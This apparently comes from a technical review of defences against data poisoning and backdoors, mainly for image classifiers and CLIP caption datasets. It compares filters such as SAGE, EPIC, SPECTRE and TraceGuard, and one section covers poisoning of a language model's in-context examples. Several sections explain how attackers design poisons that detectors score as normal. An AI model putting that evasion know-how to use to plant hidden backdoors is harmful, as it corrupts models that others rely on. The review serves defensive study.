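ĝ(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

The sums run over the 22 verified images. gⱼ is 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of x and image j, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The number τ, which the encoder learns during training, sets how much more weight the closest matches get. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the defender deletes every image that scores at least 0.5.

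For example, with τ = 13, close to one of the values in the paper, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images scores 0.83, so the defender deletes it. If its similarity to the poisons were only 0.7, it would score 0.27 and be kept. Because the clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, an image must resemble the poisons much more closely than the clean images to be deleted.

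The encoder uses the same calculation during training on CIFAR-100. It predicts the class of some images from a weighted average of the labels of others, which pushes images of the same class closer together in feature space. Han and colleagues never train it on the verified examples, because a model could easily memorise 22 images without learning anything general about poisons.

Covering every class was important. In a separate experiment, SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images were spread evenly over the classes, but 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the verified images at random. Presumably some classes then had no clean example for genuine images to match. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest balancing trusted samples by group for the same reason, though they warn that collecting enough rare examples may be difficult.

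### How SAGE compared with other filters

Han and colleagues planted 500 correctly labelled poisons in CIFAR-10, each meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. They tested three attacks. Feature collision is the method used to make the doctored dog photograph, and bullseye polytope surrounds the target in feature space with poisons. Gradient matching alters images so that training on them moves the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the attacker's label would.

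The researchers retrained only the model's last layer for the first two attacks, but trained the model from scratch for gradient matching. They limited changes to the images to 8, 16 or 22 brightness levels out of 255, and ran 20 trials of each combination. The table shows the range of attack success across the three limits.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift | Confusion Training |
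|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 0–10% | 0% | 15–35% | 5–20% |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 0–20% | 0–15% | 25–40% | 25–70% |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 5–10% | 5–10% | 20–60% | 10–15% |

Deep k-NN is the neighbour vote described earlier. Confusion Training adds clean images with random labels to the training data, which makes it hard for a model to learn the genuine classes but still lets it fit the poisons. Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other.

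Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to pick out a small set of clean images, such as 1,000 from CIFAR-10, for other defences to use. Han and colleagues used it in reverse and deleted the 1,000 images it ranked as least likely to be clean. Its weak results are therefore little evidence of how well it picks out a small clean set.

SAGE did at least as well as every other method in all nine settings, but small differences mean little because one trial out of 20 is 5 percentage points. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would still fail in all 20 trials about one time in eight. Unlike the other methods, SAGE also had two confirmed poisons from the attack it was meant to stop.

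The following table shows how many images each filter removed in the gradient-matching attack at the middle perturbation size. The fourth column gives the expected number of poisons caught by removing the same number of images at random.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Expected by chance | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
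| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 9 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 2 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 202 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 10 | 40% | 89.5% |

SAGE and EPIC reduced attack success equally, but EPIC deleted 40% of the training set and SAGE deleted less than 2%. SAGE had a recall of 96%, a false positive rate of 0.8% and a precision of 54%, which is close to the first made-up case. If SAGE had the same recall and false positive rate on the million examples in the second case, only about one in 90 of the examples it deleted would be poisoned.

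Han and colleagues also tested four backdoors, each with 500 correctly labelled poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10. Narcissus uses a pattern designed to push any image strongly towards the attacker's class. The other three use simpler triggers but place them on carefully chosen images. All models in this comparison used the same training recipe. The figures are attack success rates.

| Backdoor | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
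|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |

Activation clustering nearly stopped Narcissus but had almost no effect on Wicked-BadNets, although both attacks used the same dataset, the same number of poisons and correct labels. A defender who had tested activation clustering only on Narcissus would have badly overestimated it. The results may differ because Narcissus's stronger trigger leaves a clearer trace in the activations, but the experiment didn't test this.

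FLARE, which combines activations from every hidden layer and deletes one of two clusters, appears to be the best defence against the last three backdoors. But its models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. Some of its low attack success may be due to this poor accuracy, since a classifier that guessed at random among ten classes would give the attacker's answer only 10% of the time.

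SAGE made all four attacks less successful without much loss of accuracy, but they still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, which would be far too high for most uses. It also depends on the unknown poisons resembling the two known ones. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though each one would then be somewhat less effective. They did not test this, or what happens if one of the images verified as clean is actually a poison.

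### Why attacks failed when most poisons remained

Against the gradient-matching attack, Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, a recall of 8%, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. A finding by Yang and colleagues may explain this. They tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest set responsible for the attack's success. When the model was trained from scratch, this set contained only 8% of the poisons, or about 40.

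They explain that a poison must imitate the target's gradient across all the network's parameters, and that small pixel changes achieve this for only a few images. Deep k-NN may have happened to remove many of those images, but nobody has checked.

When only the last layer was trained, the smallest set contained around 90% of the bullseye-polytope poisons, so removing more than about a tenth of them should often stop such an attack. Some of Han and colleagues' results fit this. With the smallest changes to the images, Deep k-NN removed 13% of the bullseye-polytope poisons and attack success fell from 100% to 20%. Meta-Sift removed 6% to 8% of the feature-collision poisons and attack success did not change.

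The training setup may also explain part of the fall in accuracy with gradient matching. Test accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 90.1% after Deep k-NN removed 225 images, or 0.45% of the data. Removing so few images is very unlikely to lower accuracy by nearly five percentage points. Across all three sizes of change, every model trained from scratch after filtering had an accuracy of 88% to 91%, whichever filter Han and colleagues used.

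In the paper's backdoor experiments, the filtered and unfiltered models used the same training recipe, which included random cropping and flipping of the images. Accuracy after SAGE was 93% to 95%, at most 2.4 points below the unfiltered model's. Neither cropping nor flipping appears in the description of the gradient-matching training. Accuracy was probably lower in those experiments because the filtered and unfiltered models were trained differently, although there is no confirmation of this in the paper.

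Changes in training can also affect attack success. Yang and colleagues tested gradient matching at the smallest of the three perturbation sizes, and trained models on unfiltered and filtered data for the same number of epochs. The table shows attack success followed by test accuracy.

| Defence | 40 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 92.5% | 45%, 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21%, 91.9% | not tested |
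| Spectral signatures | 17%, 90.1% | 10%, 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9%, 84.2% | 11%, 90.9% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7%, 90.9% | 2.3%, 92.5% |

With no defence, training for 40 epochs instead of 200 reduced attack success from 45% to 25%. Deep k-NN reduced it by only another 4 points, far less than the fall from 95% to 10%. It also lowered accuracy by just 0.6 points.

But the training recipe probably can't explain the whole fall in attack success in Han and colleagues' experiment. Meta-Sift removed more poisons than Deep k-NN, yet the attack still worked 40% of the time. If both models used the same recipe, the recipe alone presumably left attack success at 40% or higher, and the particular images Deep k-NN removed, or luck, account for the rest of the fall. Training a model on the unfiltered data with the same recipe would have shown how much the recipe contributed.

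### Comparing a filter with random removal

Comparing a filter with random removal of the same number of examples shows how much the outlier score contributes. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the paper that introduced gradient matching, an outlier filter removed 500 images from CIFAR-10, and on average 248 of them were poisons. Random removal would have caught 200. The attack had altered 4% of the whole dataset, or 2,000 images, but the figures imply that the filter was choosing from a single class in which 40% of the images were poisons. When the filter removed 1,000 images, it caught 467 poisons, compared with 400 expected by chance.

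By this measure, SAGE caught 54 times as many gradient-matching poisons as random removal would have in the detailed comparison above. Deep k-NN caught 17 times as many and Meta-Sift five times as many, while EPIC caught fewer than a third as many as random removal would have. EPIC may still weaken the attack, because Yang and colleagues found that the poisons that contribute little to it have similar gradients and form large groups, which EPIC keeps, while the few that matter become isolated. So the comparison should cover attack success as well as the number of poisons removed.

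The results were worse on Tiny ImageNet, where Han and colleagues tested bullseye polytope with 250 poisons among 100,000 images. EPIC removed 40,036 images, including 87 poisons, while removing the same number at random would have caught about 100. Attack success stayed at 30%. Meta-Sift removed 1,000 images, including about three poisons, roughly what random removal would have caught. The attack then succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, up from six, but that difference could be due to chance.

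A defender can also use the lowest-scoring examples, for instance as a trusted sample. Zeng and colleagues took the 100 images with the lowest outlier scores in each class of CIFAR-10 and counted how many in the attacked class were clean. They tested five scores against four attacks, and every score did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

The most extreme case was a score that measures distance from a class centre reconstructed from the trained model. Against Narcissus, the 100 images it ranked as most normal were all poisons, whereas about 90 of 100 randomly selected images would have been clean. This may be because the Narcissus trigger is designed to make an image look typical of the class to a network.

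To compare attack success, the researcher must retrain after the random removal too, as Peri and colleagues did. Random removal stopped a third of the attacks in their test, but gradient matching can be much harder to disrupt. *Witches' Brew* reports that the attack still succeeded in all five runs on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, after random removal of half the training data, and in 60% of runs after removal of 70%. Deleting a lot of data therefore reduces the number of poisons but doesn't guarantee protection.

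Running the filter on unpoisoned data shows how many false alarms to expect. In five such runs on CIFAR-10, Tamang's activation clustering flagged nothing in three, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, about 3% of the data each time. The runs differed only in their random starting point, and Tamang could not explain the difference. *TraceGuard* (2026), whose cut-off adapts to the data, also removes examples from unpoisoned data.

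### Flagged examples are not detected poisons

In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) tested a spectral filter for in-context learning, in which a language model infers the label of a new case from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without being trained on them. The examples were tweets about human metapneumovirus (a respiratory virus), labelled by sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The simulated attacker replaced words with synonyms or inserted "not".

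The filter was preset to flag the 2% of tweets with the highest scores. At every poison rate, it flagged 874 of the 50,285 tweets (1.7%).

| Poison rate | Poisoned tweets | Tweets flagged | Reported "detection rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12,571 | 874 | 6.95% |
| 50% | 25,142 | 874 | 3.48% |
| 75% | 37,713 | 874 | 2.32% |
| 100% | 50,285 | 874 | 1.74% |

Jhuma and Faisal's "detection rate" is the number of flagged tweets divided by the number of poisoned tweets. They don't report how many of the 874 flagged tweets were actually poisoned, which is needed to calculate recall. The detection rate is only an upper limit on recall, so at least 93% of the poisoned tweets remained in every case.

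They conclude that the defence was effective, partly because accuracy after filtering was 46.67% at every poison rate. But they also say that a placeholder function simulated the language model's predictions, so this figure may not show how a real model would respond. Before filtering, accuracy was slightly higher with poisoned examples (36.9%) than with clean ones (33.4%), so it is unclear whether the attack did any harm.

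The last row of the table shows why the number flagged can't measure success. When every tweet is poisoned, 874 tweets chosen at random would give the same detection rate as the filter.

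## Poisons that do not stand out

No cut-off can reliably separate poisons from clean examples if their outlier scores are similar. This can happen because the poisons' features match those of clean examples, because the poisons make up much of their class, or because the attacker designed them to evade the filter.

### Hats, tennis balls and triggers

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no defence can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Suppose a dataset contains 300 photographs of cats in hats and almost no other hats. A model trained on it may learn that a hat means "cat". The photographs may have come from cat owners, or from an attacker who plans to make the model mistake other animals for cats by putting hats on them. If the files are the same in both cases, any score computed from them will be the same too, so we can't use it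 to tell where they came from.

Researchers generated images of hats, pasted them onto varying numbers of ImageNet cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph from another class.

Their other example is ImageNet's tennis ball class. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on the ordinary dataset classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite a finding that antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10, making models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could exploit both effects, even though the training data contain no poisons to detect.

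Classical statistics offers guarantees for removing outliers, but they depend on knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed, for example that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that we have almost no such description for photographs. Defences therefore have to assume one. SPECTRE, for instance, assumes that clean features are roughly normally distributed when it estimates their average and spread.

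The argument seems right, but it only rules out a detector that works for every dataset and every trigger. A detector could still work against most triggers attackers actually use, and SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisons in six standard attacks. The hat experiment measured the model's answers but didn't test whether a filter would have caught the pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues call the pictures at least somewhat realistic and suggest that more careful editing could make them look unmodified even to a person.

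A defender may also know things that aren't in the files, such as who sent them. If all 300 photographs came from one new account, that would be good evidence of an attack, whatever their feature vectors look like. A model that mistakes a dog in a hat for a cat has a fault worth fixing even if nobody planted it. Deleting the photographs makes sense if an attacker sent them, but if they are genuine, adding pictures of dogs in hats would probably be better.

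### What each defence takes for granted

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | Example of a defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | The attacker reduces the separation |
| The trigger is small or has some other known form | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses a larger trigger that looks natural, such as a hat |
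| Poisons do not improve accuracy on clean examples | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | The poisons have correct labels and teach the model something useful |
| The model can manage with natural features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | Certified ensembles | The model needs features that only a few examples contain |

Certified ensembles, such as one by Levine and Feizi, train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Each poison can affect only one model, so a few poisons can't overturn a clear majority. But each model sees only a small part of the data and can easily miss rare features. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an accurate ensemble can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisons.

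A defender can't confirm any of these assumptions just by examining a suspect dataset, because they all depend partly on what the attacker did. Using several defences with different assumptions may help, but each one will also delete some clean data.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, an assumption they tie to the attack's success. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it shows cat ears. Its strength is s(k), defined earlier for triggers, which measures how much one more training example with the feature helps the model on other examples that have it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra picture helps a lot with that breed, while sky and grass are weak features.

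Suppose p training examples contain the trigger and the defender trains models on random subsets that each hold a share α of the data. An average subset then contains αp poisons, and the assumption is

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature φ that also appears in p examples. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if this lead is large enough compared with the errors in their estimates, an exact search for the strongest group returns the poisons and nothing else. The faster search they used in practice has no such guarantee.

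They argue that a model trained without poisons should not respond to the trigger, so its margin in favour of the attacker's answer starts low. With all p poisons in the training set, the margin must be high or the attack fails. Somewhere in between, extra poisons must therefore raise it quickly. For example, if the margin rises from −5 to 5 over 750 poisons, each poison adds 0.013 on average.

However, this doesn't show how many poisons it takes to produce the rise. If the first 100 produce all of it, the strength at 375 poisons is zero, and a defender who trains on random halves of the data will measure the strength at too high a poison count. This seems to be what went wrong in the experiment described earlier, where the method needed subsets of 30% instead of 50%.

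They also argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first. But the defender does have a reason, because deleting mislabelled poisons does the model no harm, while deleting the pictures of a rare breed may leave it unable to recognise that breed.

The assumption held up well in most of their tests. In seven of the eight settings, the trigger's estimated effect ranked a random poison above a random clean image at least 97% of the time. That ranking used the true list of poisons. The defence doesn't have that list, and its scores ranked the poison higher 74% to 96% of the time. It compensated by deleting a lot of data. In the two attacks with 750 falsely labelled poisons, it deleted 5,000 images, at least 4,250 of them clean.

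The table compares attack success after this defence with that after two filters that rely on separation in feature space. Each range covers the attacks in one group.

| Attacks | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with false labels | 50–99% | 51–99% | 56–88% (two attacks tested) | 0.8–2.3% |
| Two with correct labels and altered images | 16–59% | 5–45% | 8–47% | 0.8–0.9% |
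| Two with correct labels and only the trigger added | 26–51% | 24–45% | 18–44% | 3.4–3.6% |

SPECTRE did surprisingly badly in the tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, given that it removed nearly every falsely labelled one-pixel poison in the tests by Hayase and colleagues. Khaddaj and colleagues used a smaller network designed for fast training, which may have separated the poisons from clean data less clearly, but they did not test this explanation.

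Their results are strong evidence that a defence can work without separation in feature space. They are weaker evidence that the strongest-feature assumption is the right replacement, because Inverse Self-Paced Learning makes a different assumption and did slightly better in six of the eight settings. That method also doesn't require training 100,000 models.

### When poisons fill a class

Most of the scores compare an example with others that have the same label, so the poisons' share of their class can matter more than their share of the dataset. *Witches' Brew* reports an attack on ImageNet that succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so the attack altered about 640 images. These all have the same label and would make up about half of a class of average size.

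In the paper's CIFAR-10 test of an outlier filter, mentioned earlier, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class (40%) were poisons. The table shows averages over six runs, with the last two rows calculated from the others.

| | No filter | Top 10% of the class deleted | Top 20% of the class deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons deleted | 0 | 248 | 467 |
| Poisons expected by chance | 0 | 200 | 400 |
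| Clean images deleted | 0 | 252 | 533 |
| Poisons left | 2,000 | 1,752 | 1,533 |
| Poisons' share of what is left | 40% | 38.9% | 38.3% |

After losing a fifth of its images, the class is almost as heavily poisoned as before.

Any outlier test has difficulty when poisons make up 40% of a class. Suppose the average poison lies a distance D from the average clean example in feature space. If poisons make up a share ε of the class, the class centre lies εD from the clean average and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned one. At 1%, these distances are 0.01D and 0.99D, so the poisons are clearly the outliers. At 40%, they are 0.4D and 0.6D, and ordinary variation within each group can easily hide the difference. Above 50%, the clean examples are farther from the centre, so the filter deletes them first.

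Neighbour scores also become less reliable, because 2,000 similar poisons give one another plenty of close neighbours. Methods that look for a direction of unusual spread can find the poisons' direction more easily at 40% than at 1%, because the poisons add about 24 times as much variance along it. But the poisoned and clean groups are then similar in size, so it is harder to tell which one to delete.

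Still, the high share probably isn't the main reason the filter failed. A perfect ranking would have put 500 poisons in the top 10%, far more than the actual 248. If poisons and clean images had been far apart, the poisons would have scored higher even at a 40% share. *Witches' Brew* reports that the poisons were distributed much like clean images in feature space, which explains the result better. The paper did not repeat the filtering test with a smaller share of poisons, which would have helped separate the two causes.

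The table also doesn't include attack success after filtering. Yang and colleagues found that only a few of the poisons do the damage in this type of attack, so a filter may not need to catch most of them. They explain that EPIC can find these few because the gradient of each one moves towards the target's from a different starting point, and so resembles neither those of its own class nor those of the other harmful poisons. At a stricter setting than the one described earlier, EPIC reduced attack success from 45% to about 1%, while test accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Deleting the examples with the highest loss worked much less well, because it removed more clean images and left many of the harmful poisons in place.

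These results came from 100 poisoned datasets, so they are good evidence that counting the poisons removed can make a defence look worse than it is. But the poisons made up only about 10% of their class, and it is unclear whether the few harmful ones would still be isolated if poisons made up 40%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get past EPIC by making the harmful poisons resemble one another. They expect this to be difficult but did not test it.

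A defense can also limit the influence of every example, so that it doesn't need to find the poisons. Differentially private training does this by capping the size of each update and adding random noise to it. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 2%, but test accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. *Witches' Brew* also found that it protected the model only with a large loss of accuracy.

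### When the attacker plans for the filter

An attacker who expects a filter can choose poisons that the filter will score as normal. Koh and colleagues raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, whichever of five outlier filters the defender used. Activation-based filters look for a separation between poisoned and clean examples, and Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can largely avoid creating one. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as a house price. They found that when the poisons were designed mainly to look normal, most defences made the predictions worse than having no defence.

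A filter can make things worse because it always has to delete something. When the poisons lie close to the model's predictions, the examples with the largest errors are often genuine, so deleting them removes good data and raises the proportion of poisons in what remains. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that many defences need an estimate of the poison rate, and that a wrong estimate makes them delete even more genuine data. Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need this estimate. It fits a model that gives a range for each prediction and rejects points that fall outside their range. It improved on earlier defences when the poisons were both well hidden and numerous.

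### Attacks made without the filter in mind

Defenders can reply that a filter still stops attackers who don't plan for it. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tested could evade their five filters. One of these, a version of an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, raised the spam classifier's error to only 10% when the defender deleted examples with high loss. That is much lower than 24%, but still about three times the error without poison.

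Qi and colleagues' results support the reply only for the best filter they tested. They compared six standard attacks with two they had designed to avoid separation, usually with 150 falsely labelled poisons. SCAn is another filter that looks for separate groups within a class.

| Filter | Poisons removed, standard attacks | Attack success afterwards | Poisons removed, hidden attacks | Attack success afterwards |
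|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 1–96% | 10–13% | 62–93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 1–95% | 0% | 76–98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 1–88% | 0% | 78–98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 1–8% | 0–7% | 69–95% |

SPECTRE stopped all six standard attacks almost completely, while each of the other filters barely weakened at least one. When Qi and colleagues cut the number of poisons in one of these attacks from 150 to 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

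Attackers may not need to know which filter they face. In experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Poisons made to look normal in a general way still got past several defences that work on different principles. Even against undisguised poisons, some of the defences helped only when poisons made up a small share of the data, for example less than 15%.

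Keeping the model secret may help more than keeping the filter secret. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They then changed the procedure without adjusting the attack, for example by using a different loss function. The attacks still got past four of the five filters, but the fifth, which deletes examples with high loss, now prevented much of the damage. This makes sense because its scores come from the trained model, which the attacker had predicted wrongly. The evidence comes from linear spam classifiers, and a cautious attacker could allow for some uncertainty about the model.

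### What hiding costs the attacker

Hiding can also make an attack less effective. In the study by Qi and colleagues, a standard attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, compared with 76.5% for the hidden attack based on it. But their other hidden attack was nearly as effective as a standard attack with a similar kind of trigger, succeeding 97.5% of the time compared with 99.9%.

They also varied how strongly the weaker of the two attacks concealed its poisons. From the least to the most concealed version, the share of poisons that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, and the attack's success rate without a defence fell from 89% to 57%. Concealment made the attack less effective, but an attack that works more than half the time and loses none of its poisons to the filter is still a serious threat.

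The number of poisons also matters. The concealment became much less effective when Qi and colleagues planted 1,000 poisons, probably because a model that sees the trigger so often learns to respond to it strongly. Planting many poisons in one class can therefore help an attacker evade scores based on the class centre, but make the poisons easier to detect with scores based on activations. In regression, however, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues expect attackers to make up for weaker poisons by planting more of them. They argue that this can take little extra effort, for example when the data come from many sensors of the same model and one security flaw gives access to them all.

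Qi and colleagues still found some difference between their hidden poisons and clean examples when they used the true labels, which mark each example as poisoned or clean, to find the boundary that best separated the two groups. A better score might therefore catch these poisons, although a defender would have to find that boundary without the labels. Earlier attacks had removed the difference completely, but only when the attacker also controlled the training process, which gives an attacker much more power than supplying some of the data.

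Recent work still depends on some separation between backdoor features and natural features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) assumes this separation and includes tests against two attacks chosen to undermine that assumption. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that guides the two kinds of features into different branches of a network during training. This defence reduced the success rate of an attack designed to make poisoned features resemble clean ones from 81% to 1.9%.

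The paper's explanation is that this kind of concealment transfers poorly to a model trained without the attacker's objective. If that holds more widely, defenders who control their own training have an advantage over attackers who can only supply data. But the result comes from one small network on CIFAR-10. The undefended model also classified only 76% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 90% for the defended one, so a routine accuracy test might have revealed that something was wrong.

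## Screening text and image-text corpora

Most of the scores described so far compare an example with others that have the same label, but captioned images from the web have no class labels. Two photographs of dogs may have the captions "Max at the beach" and "puppies for sale". Without class labels, a defender can't compute a class centre, split a class into two clusters or compare an example's label with the most common label among its neighbours. The text used to train language models usually has no class labels either.

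Spectral signatures and similar methods also need a model trained on the suspect data, which often takes too much compute for a large corpus. Defenders therefore tend to compute feature vectors with an existing encoder. For captioned images this is often CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP's training moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so a defender can measure how well a sentence fits a picture.

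### Checking each caption against its picture

CLIPScore filtering computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector and deletes the pairs with the lowest values. A photograph of a dog with the caption "a ripe banana" would score low. Developers already use the method to remove bad captions, and the web dataset LAION-400M went through such a filter before its release.

Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) uses a model that processes both images and text to compare the content of each picture with its caption. This can catch subtler mismatches, but it requires running a large model on every pair.

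Both methods evaluate each image-text pair separately, so they detect little when an attacker writes a plausible caption for every poisoned image. Label checks have a similar weakness against clean-label poisons.

### Measuring how sparse the neighbourhood is

The central finding of *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* is that poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in the feature space of a CLIP model trained on them. The paper's detector, which does not use captions, draws a random batch of training images and compares the density around each image with the density around its nearest neighbours in the batch, much as the local outlier factor does. The example in the software's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, uses 16 neighbours.

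Drawing a random batch helps isolate the poisons. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 10,000 images contains one poison on average, so that poison has no other poisons as neighbours. The instructions recommend large batches, but they assume that a batch has the same poison rate as the whole dataset. If that rate is high, they suggest comparing images with a small clean set instead.

The paper reports a running time of about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs for CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, presumably excluding the time to train the CLIP model. In the tests mentioned earlier, deleting 1% to 5% of the pairs was enough to stop the backdoors.

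Before anyone had added poison to CC3M, the detector also found a group of 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, that share the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon", as Ecosyste.ms reports. The researchers reconstructed a trigger from a public CLIP model trained on a larger dataset, CC12M. When they pasted it onto ImageNet photographs and included the cake caption among the possible answers, the model matched the photographs to that caption 98.8% of the time. They suspect nobody planted the pictures. This is a real example of what Khaddaj and colleagues described with hats, where repeated natural data has the same effect as an attack.

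Other images with high scores were placeholders that websites had substituted for deleted photographs. Removing them would probably improve the dataset, although they have nothing to do with poisoning.

### Looking for the pattern that an attack needs

An attacker can make a poisoned pair look ordinary, but the poisons still have to change the model. *TraceGuard* starts from this requirement and examines what a set of poisons must have in common for the attack to work.

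Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poisons raise J by at least κ. To a first approximation, the increase is

ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z)

Here ε is the poison rate, and z stands for a pattern that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a link between one concept and another. I(z) is the combined contribution of the poisons with that pattern, and R covers everything the approximation leaves out. If the attack succeeds and R is smaller than κ, at least one pattern must satisfy

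I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε|Z|)

where |Z| is the number of patterns. An attacker with a lower poison rate therefore needs a stronger pattern. Spreading the attack over eight patterns instead of one reduces the minimum to an eighth.

A pattern's contribution depends on how many poisons share it and on whether their gradients point the same way. If 300 gradients of equal length all point in one direction, their average is as long as each of them. If they are all perpendicular to one another, the average is only 1/√300, or about 6%, as long. For a single layer of the network, the agreement between the gradients of examples i and j is

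⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩⟨δᵢ, δⱼ⟩

The vector h is the layer's input, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Poisons that push the model towards one answer should have similar δ. If their h vectors are also similar, their gradients reinforce one another, so TraceGuard looks for groups of examples that are related in an unusual way.

The derivation doesn't show that such a group will be visible, because it concerns gradients in a model that the defender hasn't trained, and the defender sees only vectors from a ready-made encoder. Natural groups, such as the birthday cakes, can also have strong shared effects. *TraceGuard* treats the link as a prediction and tests it on five attacks, each at three strengths but with a fixed poison rate. As the attacks became stronger, the features described below separated the poisons more clearly from clean pairs. CLIPScore barely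 separated them at any strength. With a cut-off that deleted 5% of clean pairs, it caught at most 13% of the poisons at the highest strength.

### From six features to a list of deletions

TraceGuard computes six features for every example with a fixed CLIP model and the example's ten nearest neighbours.

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | similarity between the example's text and the texts of its nearest images | low |
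| Text-to-image support | similarity between its image and the images of its nearest texts | low |
| Neighbour disagreement | difference between stepping to image neighbours and then text neighbours, and doing so in the opposite order | high |
| Support gap | how much less alike the neighbours are in one medium than in the other | high |
| Text-span frequency | share of the corpus that contains the example's most common short phrase | high |
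| Erasure gain | rise in image-to-text support after deleting one phrase | high |

The first feature, for instance, is

S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ)

where e(y) is the text vector, scaled to length 1, and j runs over the k = 10 images closest to image i. For the dog with the banana caption, the nearest images are other dogs and their captions mostly mention dogs, so S is low. If the caption is "a dog on a beach, ripe banana", deleting the last two words raises S, and the erasure gain is high.

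No single feature worked for every attack. Text-span frequency found all the poisons in one of the five test attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but none in another. Averaging the features would hide such differences, so TraceGuard keeps five separate rankings, most of which combine two or more features. For each example, it counts how many rankings include that example in their top 10%. This count, a, runs from 0 to 5.

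The method then picks the ranking whose top examples most often rank high in the others too, and decides how far down it to go. For each candidate share p of the corpus, from 1% to 70%, it computes the contrast c, the average of a above the cut minus the average below it. It chooses the p with the highest value of

p(c − 2)

among those with a contrast of at least 1. Suppose the contrast is 3.7 for the top 5% and 2.3 for the top 10%. The values are 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085 and 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the cut falls at 5%.

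This first selection can be poor, so a second step revises it. If many of the selected examples share a phrase that is rare in the whole corpus, TraceGuard may replace the selection with every example that contains the phrase. It also checks for a sudden drop in a feature's values near the top of a ranking. In an attack called MP-Nav, the first selection contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean examples. After revision, it contained all the poisons and 4.4% of the clean examples. Selecting more examples from the original ranking could not have done this, because it would have kept the clean examples already selected.

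### Nineteen attacks and four filters

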